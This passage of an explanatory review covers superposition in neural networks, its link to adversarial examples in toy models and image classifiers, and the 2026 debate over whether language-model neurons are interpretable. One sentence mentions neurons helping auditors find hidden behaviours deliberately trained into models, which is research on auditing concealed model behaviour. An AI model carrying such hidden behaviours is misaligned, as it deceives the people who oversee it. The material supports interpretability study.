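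Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm. The models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

### Intervening on superposition and on robustness

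Gorton and Lewis extended the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Their toy model compressed 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 versions, lowering the probability that a feature was active from 1.0 to 0.1 across them. Sparser features led to more superposition. They then attacked each version by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They list the dip as unexplained.

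Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because it also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because when fewer features are active, an attack has fewer active ReLUs to exploit.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction, by training models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the robust model's features overlapped about half as much on average as the other's. This is better evidence of a connection, because superposition changed while the data stayed the same. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried something similar and also reduced superposition, but they eliminated it only with attacks as large as 80% of the input's norm.

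The robust models were often more robust than one would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Sparse autoencoders as a measure

In a real network nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers can't simply count them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that estimates them from a layer's activations x. It rewrites x as a sum of a few directions d_i from a learned set, which usually contains many more directions than the layer has units:

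z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = Σ z_i d_i

Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |z_i|. The first term measures how far the reconstruction x′ is from x, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the z_i at zero. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest z_i.

The triangle example shows why this method can recover overlapping features. Feature 2 alone produces the hidden activations (−0.5, 0.87). If the learned set contains W₂, a single entry of 1 reproduces them. With only the unit axes and their opposites, the autoencoder would need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the triangle's three directions, even though two axes would be enough to reconstruct every point.

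The number of features an autoencoder finds depends on its settings. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that with a weak penalty, this number kept growing as they enlarged the learned set, because the autoencoder split single features into pieces. Good scores can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

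Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for superposition in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, one trained normally and the others adversarially against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents per input (k), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since k latents can more easily capture a layer's activations when the layer has fewer features or fewer of them are active at once.

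They could not think of another explanation, but a robust network's activations might vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much. They also could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so this experiment doesn't test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. In the last stage, PGD attacks raised the average number from 126 to 351, as one might expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. They suggest that interference may accumulate only over several attack steps, but images far from the training data could also activate more features for reasons unrelated to interference.

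Bereska and colleagues used the same tool and reached a different conclusion. They calculated the share p_i of the total activation that belonged to each autoencoder feature, and turned the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. On toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

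Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition causes vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues found that the training lowered F by up to 60% in small networks classifying images into ten classes, but raised it up to twofold when there were only two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks gained more features. The researchers suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it does not.

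So if F is a valid measure, robustness doesn't always come with fewer features. F depends on how evenly activation is spread over the autoencoder's features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. The two studies of ResNet-18 also used different images and different summaries of the autoencoder. Until someone applies both measures to the same networks, the evidence from real networks is too indirect to show whether superposition increases or decreases with robustness.

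### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps between features should predict which perturbations an attacker finds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input gives the amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. A linear network with weights W_e compresses the evidence into an m-dimensional vector h, then computes each class score as w_c·h, where w_c is the direction for class c. The correct answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

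A change δ to the input raises the lead of class k over class j by (w_k − w_j)·W_e δ. For a given L2 norm, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the trained networks, the direction v_i that stored the evidence for class i nearly matched the direction w_i that read it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to v_i·(w_k − w_j), which can be large even if class i is neither the original class nor the target.

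For example, suppose three classes share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the evidence is (0.6, 0.5, 0), the scores are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.07, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Adding 0.1 of evidence for class 3 changes the scores to 0.53, 0.57 and 0.03. The network now chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If the direction for class 3 were (0.71, 0.71) instead, its evidence would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally and wouldn't change their order. Stevinson and colleagues use a similar pair of arrangements to show that the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack.

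They compared the formula with perturbations found by PGD. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, about 0 for random ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Close agreement is expected even without superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network and PGD follows the gradient that the formula describes.

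Removing the compression is a more informative test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack can make such a network score class 2 above class 1 only by giving class 2 more evidence, which also changes the correct answer. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack was 87.2% for 10 classes and 33.5% for 20. Some of that drop may be unrelated to compression, because the two highest totals tend to be closer together when there are more classes.

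Stevinson and colleagues also used the task to study transfer. If two networks have the same arrangement of directions up to a rotation, all the inner products are equal, so the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other. To vary how similar the arrangements were, they changed which inputs tended to be active together:

| Evidence in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
| --- | --- |
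| Independent for every class | 5% |
| Active together in pairs of classes | 33% |
| Active together for neighbouring classes in a cycle | 98% |

Stronger correlations constrained the arrangement of the directions more tightly. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements of separately trained networks rose from 0.18 for independent evidence to 0.92 for the cycle. At least in the toy task, this convincingly explains how shared statistics in the data can produce transfer without shared weights.

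### Class directions in image classifiers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where each row of the weight matrix is the known direction for one class. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer of m units (a bottleneck) just before the class scores. The directions for ten classes have to overlap if m is 2, but they don't have to if m is 10.

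For each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t, they calculated the overlap w_c·(w_t − w_s) for every other class c. They also estimated the perturbation's effect on the score of class c from that score's input gradient. If interference shapes the attack, the overlap and the effect should be correlated. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

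These are the results on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255:

| Units in the bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Correlation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell for ResNet-50s, from 0.80 to 0.33, although their accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 94%. So the overlaps help predict which other classes an attack affects. But part of the correlation comes from the size of the bottleneck. The values of its two units determine all ten class scores, so any shift from one class towards another has to move the remaining scores in a pattern close to the one the overlaps predict.

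The last column of the table is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between classes, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it still got about 20% right with two units and only about 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with the width of the bottleneck, so adversarial vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. If overlap in the last layer were the networks' main weakness, removing most of it should have made them more robust. The attacks must have had something else to exploit, which could include superposition in earlier layers.

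Superposition can also appear without a deliberate bottleneck. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Networks trained from different random weights had similar overlaps between their class directions, which is necessary for the explanation of transfer to hold. With two units, the direction for "cat" tended to lie near the one for "dog". But when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs. The overlaps may therefore have been similar because the networks confused the same classes. If so, they would explain less about transfer between very accurate networks.

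### Superposition and the earlier explanations

These experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not that it is necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples in narrow networks and a minor one in others.

Superposition is probably not necessary for adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method also fooled a softmax classifier with no hidden layer, which had only ten classes for 784 pixels and so didn't need to pack features into too few dimensions. Superposition doesn't explain this case, but the linear explanation does. In networks that do use superposition, the two explanations are compatible, because the overlaps between features determine which small changes add up.

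The explanation based on non-robust features in the data is harder to compare. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is hard to explain by superposition, because a new network trained on the perturbed images would have learned nothing about real images if the perturbations had exploited only accidental overlaps between features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations combine parts of the network that are useful in themselves but interfere with one another. This explanation works only if the features that overlap with "cat" also tend to occur in pictures of cats.

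That may often be true. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that interference between features that occur together can help a network reconstruct its input, and that toy networks then group related features into clusters. A perturbation that exploits such overlaps would also contain patterns that help predict the class, so the two explanations would partly describe the same thing. Elhage and colleagues found a weaker tendency of this kind, in which their models put correlated features side by side only when there wasn't room to put them at right angles.

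Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the explanations differently. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so reduces superposition. Lower superposition would then be a result of robustness and not necessarily its cause.

To test this, Elimadi used the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and treated the small ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training kept every feature at the two highest levels. But the choice of sizes made this outcome very likely. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's norm, or roughly 1, and a small feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could erase or fake any small feature completely,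 so keeping one would have been of little use to an adversarially trained network.

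## The dispute over reading single neurons

If superposition is common in language models, most of their neurons should respond to several unrelated things. Early attempts to label neurons seemed to confirm this, and many researchers switched to studying the directions that sparse autoencoders find. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than those attempts had suggested. Critics dispute some of their findings, and the two sides often mean different things by "interpretable neuron".

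### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a car feature that seemed to be spread over several of the network's dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it.

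Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, cites two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

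Automated descriptions usually come from a language model that is given passages where a neuron is strongly active and proposes what they have in common. A second model then predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description scores well if the predictions are close. A low score may mean that the neuron responds to a mixture of things, but it may also mean that the description is poor or covers the wrong thing. For example, a description of the text before a word will leave out the neuron's main effect if that effect is on which word comes next.

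### What a neuron adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Every layer adds two vectors to it, one from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately.

The neurons in this dispute are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. A block's output is

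m = Σ h_k w_k

where h_k is the activation of neuron k, and w_k is a fixed vector of weights. A neuron can therefore only ever add a multiple of one vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on the context, meaning a vector that pushes the model towards a certain kind of output.

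In many recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up projection, and its activation is SiLU(gate) × up. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Here are four cases:

| Gate | Up | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.36 |

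When the gate is positive, the neuron can add a large multiple of either w or −w. These two vectors push the model in opposite directions, so researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two poles.

The nonlinearity acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status, like that of units in a ReLU layer. Entries of the residual stream lack this status, and so do the BERT "neurons" whose labels changed from one collection of sentences to another. The BERT result is therefore weaker evidence against reading single MLP neurons than it first appears.

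### A few hundred neurons for one behaviour

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a small set of MLP neurons could account for a specific behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They chose subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is":

1. Pair each sentence with one whose subject has the other number, here "The parent".
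2. For each neuron, multiply the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the correct verb's lead, which is its score minus the score of the wrong form.
3. Keep the k neurons with the highest results. These form the circuit.
4. Fix all the other neurons at their mean activations and measure the lead on new sentences.

They scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit − lead with no neurons) / (lead of the full model − lead with no neurons)

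"No neurons" means every neuron is fixed at its mean. If the lead is 5 in the full model, 1 with no neurons and 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit at its mean and leaves the other neurons alone. It should be close to 0, because a higher value would mean neurons outside the circuit can also do the task.

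About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the two sentences. They then got smaller circuits by treating the model's nonlinear operations as linear around each input, which takes only one backward pass through the model.

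Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the entries of the MLP blocks' outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity picks out the axes of the activations but not those of the outputs. The rotation tests on image classifiers had a similar result. In networks with no activation function at the block outputs, the units in those outputs lost their advantage over random directions.

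Neuron circuits were also about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. This is a much harder comparison than one with random directions, because an autoencoder searches for directions that are easy to interpret. The comparison also measures the effect of removing units, not just what they respond to. However, the autoencoders may have been a weak benchmark. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The result therefore shows that neurons are about as good as the directions researchers had found, but better directions may exist.

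Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of Llama trained for chat answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons for this question. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying the activations in a group by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group but one. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

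The effects on the answers are good evidence that these neurons do what their labels describe. But the 23 neurons were hand-picked, so the diagram leaves out more than 90% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Rereading the original examples

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, so there is no sign that the network stored it there. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that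 cats and cars share.

Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is not the result we would expect if networks dealt with a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, because the smallest versions would then have the most mixed neurons.

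This is a good test of whether superposition explains mixed neurons in this network, but it doesn't rule out superposition in others. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks only packed features together when the features were sparse enough, and otherwise ignored the less important ones. The result also seems at odds with experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, where people found units in newer image networks no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet. Those networks differed in size and training data as well as architecture, so the two findings may not conflict. Giving people the same prediction task on Cammarata's retrained network would help settle whether they do.

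For language models, Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A pole's "job" is roughly what it responds to or helps the model predict. About 90% of the poles had a single main job, often with related minor uses. Around 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

The models, the tools and the standard for success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% estimates, so the difference between them should not be read as an improvement. The newer estimate also counts poles instead of neurons. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs could be unrelated.

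Cammarata says that the number of jobs a neuron has depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", a connection the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron gains new uses during training, each related to an existing one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think the network had combined unrelated things at random.

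### Testing descriptions of neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence for the position of Cammarata, who is a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on the strongest activations, so it matters less if a description fits only those. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments on image networks, people could predict a unit's most extreme activations but did much worse on slightly weaker ones.

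However, a 2.9% rise in loss may be more serious than it sounds. Bushnaq pointed out that a small change in loss can mean a large drop in capability, especially when the loss is already low. If doubling the training compute lowered the loss by 3%, for example, a 2.9% rise would cancel almost all of that improvement.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

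They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** Using only the description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed the neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. If removal raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of that, the simulation would undo about 0.006.
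- **Synthesis.** The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of the three. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a rough description would be enough to find the passages that do. Telling them apart from passages about Utah would require a more exact description. The simulation test is more convincing because it checks predictions token by token and measures their effect on the model.

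None of these three figures shows by itself that neurons are better than other directions. In BERT, annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so an agent might also write useful descriptions of random directions. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons compute, but their main detection score compares a neuron's passages only with random text.

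### Judging a neuron by its output

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can look mixed even if it has the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author is John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". The neuron's automated description, which covers when it activates, doesn't mention the name.

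Conversely, a neuron can seem to represent one concept when judged by its inputs but several when judged by its output. For example, it might be active only in text about chess but add a vector that makes both "knight" and "Tuesday" more likely.

To find out what a neuron's output vector means, Shone and Dunlap used a method called the J-lens. It builds on work by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who developed a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a blog post, explains the calculation:

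1. Make a small change to the residual stream at some layer.
2. Record how the last layer changes in response.
3. Average the response over many tokens and prompts, which gives a matrix J for that layer.
4. Multiply by the unembedding U, the matrix that turns the last layer into a score for every possible next token.

For a neuron with output vector w, the product UJw estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each token. A negative activation, like that of the "John" neuron, reverses the signs.

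Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. The model spreads a fact over many neurons, since making it get the fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

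These results concern what neurons output, whereas researchers gave up on neurons because of the inputs that activate them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output is bound to look more consistent than those inputs. The 1% figure also counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. It would exclude a neuron that added one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, for instance through its two poles.

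The J-lens also describes every vector by its effect on the model's words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model can put into words are a small part of its processing. If a neuron mainly contributes to an intermediate calculation, the lens may describe it incompletely.

Shone and Dunlap's second paper tests whether neurons are useful, which doesn't depend on how one counts concepts. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what they add, without training anything. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. These results would be hard to explain if most neurons were arbitrary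 mixtures, although the tests only required finding some good neurons, not understanding all of them.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Tigges and colleagues' first experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. These are the results for dense models, which have no separate experts:

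| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold. Explaining everything the largest model does for a single token would require accounting for 286,000 neurons.

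Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons (200), but the two experiments were judged by very different standards. The circuit for subject-verb agreement only had to preserve the difference between two verb forms, and the neurons outside it kept contributing their average activations. In the larger study, the model had to predict all the text nearly as well as before, and the removed neurons contributed nothing. A behaviour can therefore depend on a few hundred neurons even if the whole prediction depends on hundreds of thousands.

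The study also found that Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% excludes the neurons in the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token. They left this block untouched, so if its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together requires fewer neurons, but the model still needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons may respond to a narrow range of tokens because they receive no others. In two other such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less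 on the token's identity. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, so the router probably isn't the whole explanation.

The study weakens the claim that models are easy to understand because few of their neurons matter at any one time. It doesn't show that individual neurons serve several unrelated purposes, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each served one clear purpose.

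### Definitions and facts

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemanticity as widespread and a fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons. Their method breaks a neuron's activations into simple components, groups these into several semantic modes, and refines a description of each mode. These descriptions match the neuron's activations significantly better than descriptions written in one pass. Tigges and colleagues also divide neurons into modes, but they treat a small number of modes as evidence that neurons are interpretable. A neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" could support either view, depending on whether the two phrases count as one meaning or two.

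"Superposition" also has more than one meaning in this debate. Cammarata mostly argues against the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, but features can also share the residual stream. If a residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and the next MLP block has 4,000 neurons, the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron represents exactly one feature. Features could therefore still interfere with each other, and that interference might cause adversarial examples.

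Comparing separately trained networks could help test whether the things that share a neuron are related. According to Cammarata, superposition implies that a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways. If so, networks trained from different random weights should often have neurons that combine different things. If neurons instead come to combine things by generalising, the same combinations should appear more often. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments suggest that this test would need care. When features occurred together, their separately trained toy networks arranged them similarly even under superposition.

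Another open question is whether descriptions of neurons still work on unfamiliar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that success on ordinary text isn't enough, because researchers want to understand models largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The post proposes testing descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

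The sharpest criticism is about what labelled neurons would explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that the work isn't a full solution and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

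Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a label for each neuron leaves out how the neurons work together. When Arora and colleagues studied the connections in their circuits, they examined only the 1,000 most important neurons, which still left up to 500,000 possible connections for a single sentence.
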